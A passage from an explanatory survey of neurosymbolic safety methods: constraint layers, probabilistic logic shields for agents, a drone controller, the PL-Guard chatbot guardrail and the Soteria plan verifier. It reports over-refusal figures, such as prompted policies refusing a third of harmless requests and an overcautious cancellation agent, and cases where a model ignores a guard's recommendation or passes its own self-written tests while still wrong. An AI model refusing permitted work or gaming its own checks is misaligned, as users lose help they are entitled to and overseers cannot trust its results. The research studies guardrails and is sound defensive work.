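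- training through the layer: −ln 0.483 = 1.273 − 0.545 = 0.728

The semantic loss penalises the network for giving probability to forbidden answers. Training through the layer removes this penalty because the layer deletes those answers. The network can then do well by raising A's probability to 0.99 and leaving B's at 0.6. The layer turns these into a 97.5% probability for A alone, but without it the most likely prescription is the forbidden one, both drugs, at 59.4%. Removing the layer after training would therefore be a mistake, as it was for the *Snake* agents that trained with a shield and then played without one.

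The opposite arrangement trains the network in the ordinary way and adds a conditioning layer only when the system is in use. One advantage is that, if every correct answer obeys the rule, adding the layer never turns a correct answer from the same network into a wrong one, as Ledaguenel and colleagues prove. If the network's most likely answer is correct, it is also the most likely of the permitted answers. The assumption fails for a patient who really does need both drugs, because the layer makes the correct answer impossible.

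Conditioning in use also lets developers change the rule without retraining the network, for example when doctors discover a new drug interaction. According to *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (2024), this method requires finding only the most probable permitted answer, whereas the semantic loss requires adding up the probabilities of all permitted answers. Both problems are hard in general, but finding the single best answer is usually much easier.

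### Casper: moving to a permitted answer one variable at a time

Konathala and colleagues avoid the sum altogether. Their layer, Casper, goes through the variables in an order the user chooses. If a variable's highest-scoring value is compatible with the choices so far, Casper keeps it. Otherwise, it changes the scores slightly so that the best permitted value ranks first. This change approximates a projection, which moves the scores to the nearest set that meets the condition.

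For the patient, Casper might start with drug A. "Yes" scores 0.7 and stays. Drug B must now be "no", but the scores are 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no". With a margin of 0.01, Casper changes them to

no: (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.505

yes: 0.505 − 0.01 = 0.495

and the prescription is A alone. If the user puts drug B first, the result is B alone, although the network considers that less likely. Casper therefore guarantees a permitted answer but not the most probable one.

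The guarantee applies only to the highest-scoring values. If a developer treated Casper's output as probabilities and drew each drug at random, the prescription would contain both drugs about 35% of the time (0.7 × 0.495). A semantic probabilistic layer avoids this problem by assigning probabilities to whole prescriptions.

Choosing one variable at a time could lead to a dead end. Suppose a second rule requires drug B. If Casper chose A first, no permitted value would remain for B. A compilation step prevents this by combining the two rules in advance into a new one, "not A", which applies before the first choice. Like a shield, Casper excludes choices that would leave no permitted continuation.

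Compilation takes time of the order of

(r + n) · k^(w+1)

for r rules and n variables with at most k values each. The number w, called the conflict width, is the largest number of earlier variables that restrict any one variable after the rules have been combined. Casper can therefore handle thousands of variables if each depends on only a few others, but densely connected rules are still a problem.

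Konathala and colleagues tested Casper on *Warcraft* maps of two sizes. They compared it with the network alone and with CCN+, an earlier layer that also guarantees valid paths. They also tried using Casper only during training and adding it only after training.

| Method | Valid, 12×12 | Cheapest path, 12×12 | Valid, 30×30 | Cheapest path, 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
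| CCN+ | 100% | 74.2% | Timed out | Timed out |
| Casper in training only | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| Casper added after training | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
| Casper throughout | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |

Training with Casper added almost nothing, as the differences between the last two rows are smaller than the variation between training runs. An outside check could also have blocked every invalid path, but it would have left 37.5% of the small maps and 93.6% of the large ones without a path. Nearly all of Casper's advantage over such a check comes from replacing invalid paths with valid ones, which developers can do for a network they have already trained.

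Casper took 11.8 seconds per pass through the training data for the small maps and 80.8 seconds for the large ones, while CCN+ took 202.8 seconds for the small maps. CTSketch, an approximate method, took 2 seconds for the small maps and 18 seconds for the large ones, but only 62.8% of its paths were valid on the small maps and 6.1% on the large ones.

The semantic probabilistic layer timed out on both map sizes, which is surprising because its developers had used it on 12-by-12 maps in 2022. However, the two papers expressed the path rule differently, which can change the size of the circuit. In the 2022 paper, 78.2% of the layer's paths matched the reference exactly. Casper scored 73.9% on this measure in its own tests, but the set-ups differed, so the comparison is rough. The time-outs show that Casper works better with this version of the rule, but not that it is more accurate on maps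 that both can process.

A valid answer can still be a poor one. On the large maps, every path from Casper was valid, but only 12.1% had the lowest possible cost and 40.5% were within 10% of it. In the digit-sum task, Casper was the only exact method that could handle more than two digits, and with 1,024 digits it needed 240 seconds per pass through the training data. Its predicted digits always added up to its predicted total, but that total was correct only 2.4% of the time. A classifier that reads each digit with 99.5% accuracy would read all 1,024 correctly only 0.6% of the time, and the rule does not determine which of the many consistent readings is correct.

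Rules help more when they exclude most of the wrong answers. On Sudoku puzzles with handwritten digits, a neural solver with Casper completed 66.0% of the boards correctly, compared with 25.2% for the best approximate method.

### Continuous outputs: doses and positions

Casper and the semantic probabilistic layer work only when each output has a limited number of possible values. For doses, speeds or positions, the permitted mass is an integral over infinitely many answers. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a layer called PAL that calculates this integral exactly. The rules can combine linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not".

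Suppose that the network now predicts a dose of each drug, as a fraction of its maximum, and considers all pairs of doses equally likely. The rule is that at least one dose must be low:

dose of A ≤ 0.3 or dose of B ≤ 0.4

A random pair breaks the first condition with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.6, so it breaks both with probability 0.42, and the permitted probability is again 0.58. PAL sets the probability density to zero wherever both doses are too high and raises it from 1 to about 1.72 (1/0.58) everywhere else.

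The permitted doses form an L-shaped region, which PAL divides into simple pieces, such as rectangles with areas of 0.3 × 1 and 0.7 × 0.4. It then splits these into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, and integrates over each one. This works because PAL requires the density to be a polynomial and has the network output its coefficients. For a density of λ₀ + λ₁a, where a is the dose of drug A, the permitted mass is

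0.58λ₀ + 0.227λ₁

The numbers 0.58 and 0.227 depend only on the rule, so PAL calculates them once before training. For each new patient, it only has to insert that patient's λ₀ and λ₁.

Kurscheidt and colleagues tested PAL on aerial recordings of people and vehicles on the Stanford campus. They marked buildings and other obstacles by hand in two scenes, and had each model predict other positions on a track from five points along it. A neural network that output an ordinary mixture of bell curves put 20–21% of its probability on the obstacles in the first scene and 14–15% in the second. DeepSeaProbLog, which rewards obeying the rule during training, put 49% and 36% there, and PAL put none. PAL was also more accurate. It gave the true positions about 1.75 times the probability density that the best ordinary mixture gave them in the first scene, and 1.35 times in the second.

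The most complicated integral in the campus experiments took 17 seconds on one graphics processor. In a separate test, Kurscheidt and colleagues compared PAL's method with rejection sampling, which estimates the permitted mass by drawing random points and counting how many obey the rule. PAL's method handled 10,000 inputs in under 10 seconds, while rejection sampling took up to an hour. The number of rejected points grew exponentially with the number of dimensions. PAL also needs more computation as dimensions increase, regions become more complicated and polynomials rise in degree, so it suits a few closely related quantities better than hundreds.

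PAL guarantees only the constraints written in its formula. In the campus experiment, the rule applied to individual positions, so two permitted positions could lie on opposite sides of a building, with the straight line between them passing through it. To exclude such a movement, the developers would have to write a rule about the whole route, which would involve more variables and a harder integral.

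## How can rules reason over facts that are only probably true?

The rules in the previous section restrict what a network may output, and a program can check them exactly, for example by testing whether a prescription contains two particular drugs. Many safety rules depend on facts about the world. In the rule "Do not accelerate if there is an obstacle ahead", the condition must be either true or false, but a camera network may give "obstacle ahead" a probability of 0.8.

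The simplest solution is to round, treating every fact with a probability above 0.5 as true and every other fact as false. The system can then apply its rules, but it treats 0.51 and 0.99 the same, and if the probability of an obstacle is 0.4, a self-driving car drives as though the road were clear. The alternative is to carry the probabilities through the rules and calculate how likely each conclusion is.

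### ProbLog: adding up possible worlds

De Raedt, Kimmig and Toivonen (2007), in *ProbLog*, introduced a programming language for this calculation. A programmer attaches probabilities to facts and writes ordinary exact rules on top of them. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, explain the language with a burglar alarm. There is a burglary with probability 0.1 and an earthquake with probability 0.2, and a neighbour, Mary, hears alarms with probability 0.5. Two rules complete the program:

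- The alarm sounds if there is a burglary or an earthquake.
- Mary calls if the alarm sounds and she hears it.

Each way of making the three facts true or false is a possible world. ProbLog treats the facts as independent, so the probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its facts. Nothing is uncertain within a world, so the rules determine whether Mary calls. She calls in three of the eight worlds.

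| Burglary | Earthquake | Mary hears alarms | Probability of this world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 |

The probability that Mary calls is the sum, 0.14. ProbLog avoids listing every world by compiling the program into the same kind of circuit that calculates the permitted mass.

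### DeepProbLog: letting a network supply the facts

In DeepProbLog, a neural network supplies some of the probabilities. The standard test uses pairs of handwritten digits. The training labels give only the sum of each pair, and the program contains the rule that the sum is the first digit plus the second.

Suppose that the images show a 0 and a 1. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being 0 and 0.1 of being 1, and gives the second 0.2 and 0.6. Two worlds lead to a sum of 1, so its probability is

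0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50

Training adjusts the network to raise the sum's probability. Each extra percentage point of probability for "the first image is 0" raises it by 0.6 points, while an extra point for "the first image is 1" raises it by only 0.2. The network therefore moves towards the correct reading, even though neither image is labelled with its digit.

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019), an extended version of the paper, compares this system with a conventional network that predicts the sum directly.

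| Training pairs | Conventional network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

DeepProbLog's network has to learn only ten digits, whereas the conventional network has to learn what to do with 100 combinations of digits. With 300 pairs, DeepProbLog's accuracy varied between runs by about 25 percentage points either way. After the researchers changed only the rules, the digit network could also be used to add two-digit numbers, with 93.4% accuracy and no further training.

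The program can also account for errors in its training data. The researchers replaced 60% of the sums with random numbers and added the fact "this label is noise" to the program, leaving the system to learn its probability. The system estimated the share of noise at 61.8% and reached 94.1% accuracy, compared with 52.7% for the conventional network. But rules do not always force a network to read the digits correctly. When the only requirement was that a third image show the sum of the first two, the network learned to read every image as 0. The researchers corrected this by adding a penalty for giving the same answer everywhere.

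### Making dangerous actions less likely

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use ProbLog to decide what an agent should do. In their driving example, a network reports an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and a rule gives a 0.9 probability of a crash if the car accelerates towards an obstacle. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The program makes the same calculation for every action, and the shield then changes the agent's probabilities:

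new probability of a = old probability of a × probability that a is safe / total

The total is the sum of these products over all actions, which is also the probability that the original agent would act safely.

Suppose in another situation the agent accelerates with probability 0.6 and brakes with probability 0.4. Accelerating is safe with probability 0.5 and braking with probability 0.95.

| Action | Old probability | Probability of being safe | Product | New probability |
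|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.68 = 0.44 |
| Brake | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.38 / 0.68 = 0.56 |

The shielded agent still accelerates 44% of the time. Its overall safety is 0.44 × 0.5 + 0.56 × 0.95, or about 0.75, compared with 0.68 without the shield.

This gain is small for a shield. In the previous section, conditioning on a rule removed every violation because the network's answer alone determined whether the rule held. Here, safety also depends on whether the obstacle is real, which the agent doesn't know when it acts. The formula gives the share of safe outcomes in which the agent accelerates, and accelerating often turns out to be safe.

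Yang and colleagues prove that the new policy is at least as safe as the old one, according to the program's own probabilities. The increase in safety equals the variance of the actions' safety divided by the old policy's overall safety, here 0.0486/0.68, or about 0.07. If all the actions are equally dangerous, the variance is zero and the shield leaves the policy unchanged.

### Thresholds and reweighting

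A hard threshold uses the same safety probabilities but forbids every action below a chosen limit.

| Method | Chance of accelerating | Overall safety |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 60% | 0.68 |
| Reweighting | 44% | 0.75 |
| Threshold of 0.9 | 0% | 0.95 |
| Threshold of 0.4 | 60% | 0.68 |

The threshold guarantees that every action the agent takes has an estimated safety of at least the limit, whereas reweighting guarantees only that the average estimated safety does not fall. Reweighting rules out an action completely only if its probability of being safe is exactly zero. If accelerating were safe with probability 0.05 and braking with probability 0.095, the shielded agent would again accelerate 44% of the time, because only the ratio of the safety probabilities matters. A threshold would block both actions, and the agent would need a fallback. The two methods give the same result when every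 action is either certainly safe or certainly unsafe and at least one is safe.

Reweighting has advantages during training. Its effect changes gradually with the estimated probability, whereas a threshold of 0.9 treats 0.89 and 0.91 as opposites. It also leaves the agent something to do unless every action is certain to be unsafe, and gradients can pass through its formula, as they do through DeepProbLog's rules. For a finished system in which one bad action could kill someone, the threshold's guarantee is more useful.

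A designer can also set a minimum safety level for the whole policy. If that minimum is 0.9, the agent in this example could accelerate at most 11% of the time. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield of this general type, which restricts the agent to certain probability distributions over actions. The shield uses a model of the environment learned from data and, under stated assumptions, guarantees safety in the real environment with high confidence.

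A shield that checks each step separately does not limit the total risk of a long run. As one remedy, Heck and colleagues describe an "optimistic" shield that adds up how much risk the agent has taken beyond the unavoidable minimum. Once this total exceeds the limit, the shield permits only the safest actions, though the guarantee is still weak.

### Experiments with probabilistic shields

Yang and colleagues tested their shield in three simulated environments. In the first two, an agent collected stars while avoiding fires, which stayed still in one version and moved in the other. In the third, it drove around a track without touching the grass. Networks detected the hazards with an accuracy above 99%. A hard shield used the same networks but rounded their outputs to 0 or 1.

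Over all of training, agents with the probabilistic shield committed 51.3% fewer violations than unshielded agents and 24.5% fewer than agents with the hard shield. They also earned slightly more reward. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to keeping the probabilities instead of rounding them. However, when the researchers gave the agents perfect sensors, the reductions were almost the same, at 50.2% and 25.7%, so most of the advantage must have come from something else.

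One likely source is the training method. An agent trained with the hard shield updates its policy as if it had chosen freely among all actions, even though the shield had removed some, and this can lead to a poor policy. The probabilistic system also added a penalty for unsafe policies, based on the semantic loss. With noisy sensors, the full system had 15.5% fewer violations than a version without the penalty, which suggests that reweighting alone would have had only about a tenth fewer violations than the hard shield.

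On the race track, the hard shield caused 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors showed where the grass was but not how momentum would carry the car onto it. One solution is to write rules that cover events further ahead, which Yang and colleagues tried in the game with moving fires.

| Steps considered | Sensors | Circuit size | Time to evaluate | Violations (normalised) |
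|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | Not reported |

Each extra step made the agent safer, but at four steps a single evaluation took almost half a minute.

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, replace the larger circuit with learning. Their agent chooses between options, which are behaviours that last several steps, such as "drive north to the next junction". An option is safe only if every step is, so its safety along a given path is the product of the steps' safety. Since the path can vary, a network called a critic learns the average from experience:

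safety of the option now = safety of this step × (chance that the option ends + chance that it continues × safety of the option from the next state)

The first factor comes from the one-step ProbLog program, and the last is the critic's current estimate. The shield then reweights the options the same way it reweights single actions.

The researchers tested this in LogiCity, a simulated town where pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours. On one map, the car repeated its previous move 30% of the time, whatever the agent chose, so braking close to the pedestrians could fail. Agents with the option shield committed 75% fewer violations than agents with a one-step shield when the critic learned during the task, and 98% fewer when it had learned beforehand. Learning beforehand requires a separate phase of data collection, which may be impractical for a physical robot. On a bigger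 map, agents with the one-step shield committed few violations but never learned to reach the goal, while agents with the option shield learned to reach it.

These experiments assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors. All the uncertainty came from how the car moved, so the results support looking further ahead but do not test reasoning over uncertain facts. The critic is also a learned estimate and lacks the proof that comes with a shield computed from a full model.

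### A drone that allows for its own errors

Even if a drone's map is accurate, the drone may not fly exactly where its controller sends it. *The Constitutional Controller* (Kohaut, Divo and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes control error in the probability of obeying the rules. In the test area, a small drone had to avoid flying over red blocks, keep its distance from yellow ones and stay below 0.8 metres per second over green ones. A probabilistic logic program combined these rules with an uncertain map and gave the probability of compliance at every position.

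From test flights, a network learned how far the drone strayed from its intended position at different speeds, headings and controller settings. The system averages the compliance probability over these possible errors, so a narrow gap between yellow blocks looks acceptable at low speed and dangerous at high speed. It then chooses the path with the lowest total of

−2 ln(probability of compliance) + travel time

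over the points on the path.

The researchers compared the Constitutional Controller with an earlier planner that used the same rules and map but ignored control error. Each system made 15 flights at each of three speeds. The earlier planner always took the short central route and crashed on 11 of its 15 flights at the highest speed, but never at the lower speeds. The Constitutional Controller switched to longer routes when necessary and never crashed. The difference at the highest speed is clear even with so few flights, though 15 flights without a crash are still consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 18%.

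The rules in this system add penalties to a route but don't forbid it. Passing a point where the probability of compliance is 0.5 instead of 0.95 adds the same penalty as 1.28 extra units of travel time, so the drone would take the riskier route if the detour were long enough. Kohaut and colleagues acknowledge that the weights affect how the drone behaves and that each new source of control error may need its own calibration.

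### PL-Guard: probabilistic rules for a chatbot

Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, apply the same approach to a chatbot's replies:

1. The chatbot drafts a reply.
2. For each predicate, such as "the request is harmful" or "the reply refuses", a language model answers "True" or "False". The system records the probabilities of the two words and rescales them to add up to 1.
3. ProbLog combines the predicates into the probability that each rule applies.
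4. If a rule for unsafe replies exceeds 0.5, the chatbot must refuse or rewrite. Otherwise, if a rule for unnecessary refusals exceeds 0.5, it must answer helpfully. If neither happens, the draft's approach stands.
5. The chatbot writes its final reply with these results in its prompt.

For example, a chatbot refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The system assigned a probability of 0.867 to "the reply refuses" and 0.621 to "the context is benign". Their product is about 0.54, which was just enough to trigger an instruction to answer.

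Step 4 uses the strongest single rule because many weak ones can add up to a false alarm. The main version of the policy has eight rules for unsafe replies. If each applied independently with probability 0.1, the probability that at least one applied would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%.

The researchers tested PL-Guard on XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless requests, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 harmful ones. The chatbot was Phi-3, a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024, and a newer model graded the replies.

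| Method | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

Compared with the judge, PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful replies and refused 23 more harmless requests. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a harmful reply is than an unnecessary refusal. The experiment doesn't show that the probabilistic logic caused the difference, because a stricter judge might have reached the same balance. The paper doesn't include a version that rounds each predicate to true or false before applying the rules, which would have directly tested whether keeping the probabilities helps.

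Making the rules more detailed, from 4 predicates to 16, reduced harmful replies from 2.0% to 0.5%, but going to 24 brought no further change. The system showed which predicates and rules led to each decision, so a developer could find and correct a bad one. However, nothing checks the reply from step 5, so the chatbot may ignore the recommendation.

### When the probabilities are wrong

All these calculations need calibrated probabilities. A network is calibrated if, among the facts to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% are true. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that PL-Guard's scores are not calibrated. The relative probability of "True" and "False" reflects how a language model completes a sentence, and may not match how often the statement is correct.

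In the driving example, suppose the program estimates that accelerating is safe with probability 0.9 when the true figure is 0.5. The reweighted agent would accelerate 59% of the time. Its estimated safety would be 0.92, but its real safety would be 0.69, barely above the 0.68 it would have without a shield. A threshold of 0.9 would let the agent accelerate as often as it would without a shield. If the program swapped the safety estimates for the two actions, reweighting would reduce real safety to 0.62. The proof that the shielded policy is always safer therefore applies to safety as the program estimates it, and to real safety only if those estimates are accurate.

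Developers can adjust the scores using examples with known answers. Chatterji and colleagues suggest several ways to do this, including separate adjustments for high-risk predicates. But a network calibrated on one kind of data can be badly calibrated on another.

### When the facts depend on one another

Even perfectly calibrated probabilities can give a wrong answer if a program treats related facts as independent, as in the earlier case of two equally good drugs. If a camera shows one pedestrian near a car but not which side she is on, "left" and "right" each have a probability of 50%, and the program calculates a 25% chance that both sides are clear, even though she must be on one of them.

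PL-Guard has the same problem, because harmful requests and harmful replies tend to occur together. If each has a probability of 0.7, their product is 0.49, just below the threshold for intervening. If the two always occurred together, the correct probability would be 0.7 and the system would intervene.

Training can make this worse. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* that common training methods push networks with independent outputs towards overconfidence. In the pedestrian example, a rule that exactly one side is occupied has probability 1 only if the network gives one side probability 1 and the other 0. Training on the rule therefore rewards the network for committing to a side, even when the image contains no evidence for either.

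Researchers disagree about how much the independence assumption matters in practice. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) responds to sceptics by proving that a model that treats concepts as independent can never represent uncertainty over certain combinations of them. The proof doesn't show how often real systems need to represent that uncertainty.

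ProbLog partly solves this problem by letting a programmer replace several independent facts with one choice between outcomes that exclude each other. For example, a choice with probability 0.5 for "left" and 0.5 for "right" handles the pedestrian correctly. But the programmer has to know which facts are related, and fully describing 20 related yes-or-no facts requires probabilities for over a million combinations.

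Errors can also be related over time. If a camera misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses her in three consecutive frames is 1 in 1,000. If the misses happen because the sun is low, a miss in one frame will probably be followed by misses in the next two, and the chance of missing her in all three may be close to 1 in 10.

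## What changes when a solver or verifier helps construct the decision?

In most of the systems described so far, a network makes the decision and rules restrict it or adjust its probabilities. Rules can also help construct the decision. A solver can take facts that a network has extracted from its input and search for a decision that satisfies every rule. A verifier can check a finished answer and return any errors for the model to fix. An agent can also write its plan as a program, so that software can check the plan before it runs or control where its data goes.

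### The network reads and the solver decides

*NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) solves Sudoku puzzles from images. A small network reads the board and gives each of the 81 cells a probability of being empty or of holding each digit. The rules of Sudoku require every row, column and 3-by-3 box to contain each digit from 1 to 9. *NeurASP* writes them as a short program in answer set programming, a logic language whose solver finds the combinations of facts that satisfy all the rules. The solver excludes any reading of the board that has no solution, and fills in the empty cells.

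The rules also correct the reading. If a digit could be a 1 or a 2 and the same row already contains a 1, it must be a 2.

| Training images | Boards read correctly by the network alone | With the row, column and box rules | When a full solution must also exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15% | 49% | 71% |
| 19 | 72% | 90% | 95% |
| 23 | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The system always solves a board it has read correctly, so the last column also gives the share of puzzles solved. With 15 training images, the other 29% of answers obey the rules of Sudoku but solve a different puzzle from the one in the image.

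Changing the rules rarely requires changing the network. For Sudoku-X, which also forbids repeated digits on the diagonals, the researchers added two rules and kept the network. For a variant with coloured boxes, they had to retrain it on 70 images.

### Decision tables

Companies divide the work in the same way for decisions such as loan approvals. A decision table lists the possible combinations of conditions and gives a result for each. The airline's cancellation policy would look like this:

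| Any flight flown? | Booked within 24 hours, cancelled by the airline, or business class? | Insurance covers the reason? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Either | Transfer to a human |
| No | Yes | Either | Cancel |
| No | No | Yes | Cancel |
| No | No | No | Refuse |

The agent looks up most of these facts and judges whether the insurance covers the customer's reason. The table then returns the decision. A gate can stop a forbidden cancellation, but it cannot make an overcautious agent grant a permitted one. The table prevents both errors if the facts are right and the agent carries out the decision.

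*Decision Models in Agentic Architectures*, Alex Porcelli's talk at QCon AI, describes a financial company that evaluates decision models millions of times a day and lets its agents call the same models. When an analyst asks about a customer's risk, the agent gathers information from documents and bank records, and the decision model classifies the risk. Each rule remains separate, so staff can find the one to change when a regulation changes. Porcelli runs a company in this field and gives figures for speed but not for errors.

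An agent with access to a decision model may not use it properly. Kong and colleagues list three failures from earlier research on language models with tools: the language model answers without calling the tool, describes the problem to it incorrectly, or ignores its result. Developers can prevent the first and third by having ordinary code call the decision model and carry out its decision. The language model then only supplies the facts, although it can still get those wrong.

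### Propose, check and repair

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. To check a completed Sudoku, a program only has to go through the rows, columns and boxes once. Kong and colleagues build a general procedure on this difference:

1. A network proposes an answer.
2. A verifier checks it against every rule.
3. If the answer breaks a rule, the verifier reports where, for example that two cells in row 3 both contain a 5.
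4. The network tries again with this report added to its input.
5. After a set number of failures, a solver finds an answer or proves that none exists.

Every answer has either passed the verifier or come from the solver. If both work correctly, no answer breaks a rule, however bad the network is.

The argument for this design rests largely on networks that learned Sudoku from examples. SATNet solved 98.3% of test puzzles with 31 to 42 digits filled in, like those it had trained on, but only 3.2% of harder puzzles with 17 to 34 filled in. AKOrN, a newer network, solved 89.5% of the harder puzzles, but generated 4,096 candidate solutions for each. Tdoku, a conventional solver, solves a typical puzzle in about 2.7 microseconds and the hardest in about 42.

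These results show that a network can do very well on familiar puzzles without learning the rules reliably. But they give little reason to use the full procedure for Sudoku. Kong and colleagues note that with AKOrN as the proposer, only 10.5% of puzzles would need the solver. However, they estimate that a network takes about 10 milliseconds to answer, and Tdoku could solve more than 3,000 typical puzzles in that time. If the puzzle is already in digital form, the solver alone is faster and just as reliable. A network helps when the input is an image or the solver is slow.

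Kong and colleagues also cite results from other fields, where the strength of the verifier varies. GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems rose from 80% to 91% when it revised its programs after running tests. It had written the tests itself, so a program could pass them and still be wrong. On delivery routes with 100 stops and fixed time windows, one network produced impossible routes 38.22% of the time, compared with 0.03% for a different system that repaired its routes. A guarantee would still require a final check. Lean, a proof language that accepts only valid proofs, is the strongest verifier of the three. BFS-Prover-V2, which had Lean check each step, proved 95.08% of the problems in one benchmark. It found no proof for the rest, which is much less harmful than producing a false one.

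### Can a network guarantee hard constraints by itself?

Kong and colleagues claim that no network architecture can guarantee that its outputs follow rules like Sudoku's without "resolving P vs. NP". P vs. NP is the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Sudoku, generalized to grids of any size, is among the hardest of these problems. If a computer can't, as most researchers expect, then no method can solve every grid in a time that grows only polynomially with the grid's size.

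That limit applies to solvers as well as networks. A solver can guarantee an answer because it may search for as long as it needs, though a very large grid could take impractically long. A network with a fixed amount of computation per answer cannot keep searching, so the argument is sound to that extent.

It does not apply to ordinary 9-by-9 puzzles, because there are finitely many of them and someone could in principle build a complete search into a network's layers. The constraint layers in Casper and the semantic probabilistic layer guarantee valid routes across maps, after a compilation step that can take exponentially long in the worst case. Architecture can therefore guarantee that outputs satisfy some hard combinatorial rules when that compilation is feasible.

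The P versus NP question also concerns finding an answer every time. This is harder than never giving a wrong answer, because a system that may return "no answer found" can check each candidate quickly and withhold any that breaks a rule.

Kong and colleagues also cite a proof that, whatever computable function a network approximates, it will make errors on some inputs. This claim is too general to be right, since a single artificial neuron can compute "A and B" for two true-or-false inputs without error. They say they would give up their thesis if a purely neural system broke the rules on fewer than 1% of unfamiliar puzzles. Such a result would be impressive, but a measured error rate would still not certify any particular answer.

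They also compare NeurASP's 25 training images with the 216,000 examples used to train a network called RRN. Kong and colleagues write that RRN had to learn to read images as well as the rules, but according to Yang, Ishay and Lee, it received the boards as text. RRN needed its examples to learn rules that NeurASP's developers had written in a few lines. The comparison is a good argument for writing down rules that people already know, but it is little evidence of which system learns better.

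The evidence on language models is out of date. GPT-5, released in August 2025, solved 33% of a set of difficult puzzles from Sudoku-Bench, but we can't tell from that score what the models of late 2026 can do.

### Soteria: proving a plan before it runs

Soteria, the planner in the cancellation example, applies these ideas to an agent that uses tools. Its plans, which He and colleagues call guarded transition systems, use guards to decide which tool call may come next. The plan in that example looked up the reservation, cancelled it if the booking was at most 24 hours old, and otherwise refused.

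The verifier, Dafny, derives a formula Σ(s) for each stage s of the plan, describing what must be true whenever the plan reaches that stage. At the cancelling stage, for example, the formula includes the condition that the booking is at most 24 hours old. Dafny uses these formulas for three checks.

The first concerns tool contracts. Each tool has a precondition, which its inputs must meet, and a postcondition, which describes its result. A payment tool might require a positive amount. For every call, Dafny must prove

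Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P(v)

where g is the guard on the call, v its inputs and P the tool's precondition.

The second check is for progress. Every stage must be reachable, and at least one guard must be true whenever the plan arrives at a stage with guards g₁ to gₙ:

Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ g₂ ∨ … ∨ gₙ

The guards "24 hours or less" and "more than 24 hours" pass this check. If the second were "more than 25 hours", the plan would get stuck on a booking made exactly 25 hours ago, and Dafny would reject it. Soteria also forbids loops, so a plan that passes always finishes if its tools respond.

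The third check is whether the plan complies with the policy. Dafny keeps an imaginary log of the calls on each path through the plan, with their order, inputs and results. It must prove that the log satisfies every rule at every end point. The example plan fails this check because its cancellation path never checks the flown status. The log also records which results went into each value, so a rule can require a refund amount to come from a reservation look-up.

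The model gets up to eight retries to repair the plan. If some rules remain unproved, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan and warns the agent about those rules. To make plans simpler, He and colleagues provide verified sub-plans for common procedures, which a plan can call like tools. On airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed every check when sub-plans were available, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

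### After a block

A language model then carries out the plan, which it receives as a flowchart that gets shorter as results arrive. The model may also make calls outside the plan, and the run-time monitor checks every call against the rules. If a customer wants to cancel one reservation and see the details of another, the monitor allows the extra look-up because it breaks no rule. Soteria also has a strict mode that blocks any call outside the plan, including this look-up.

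If the model tries to cancel before checking the flown status, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing check. An ordinary gate could do the same, but Soteria adds the flowchart, which shows the remaining steps and any other branch the agent could take. If no branch fits, the model has to use the reason for the block to work out what to do.

### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs such as managing files and editing documents. They compared it with an agent that had only the written policy and with three guardrail systems, including AgentSpec. With Soteria, none of the four models broke a rule on any task. The highest conformance for any other system was 93%.

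A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. Each cell below gives the best competing system's success rate first and Soteria's second.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% / 60.0% | 20.2% / 35.1% | 2.3% / 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% / 62.0% | 38.6% / 45.6% | 2.3% / 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% / 70.0% | 31.6% / 56.1% | 4.7% / 9.3% |
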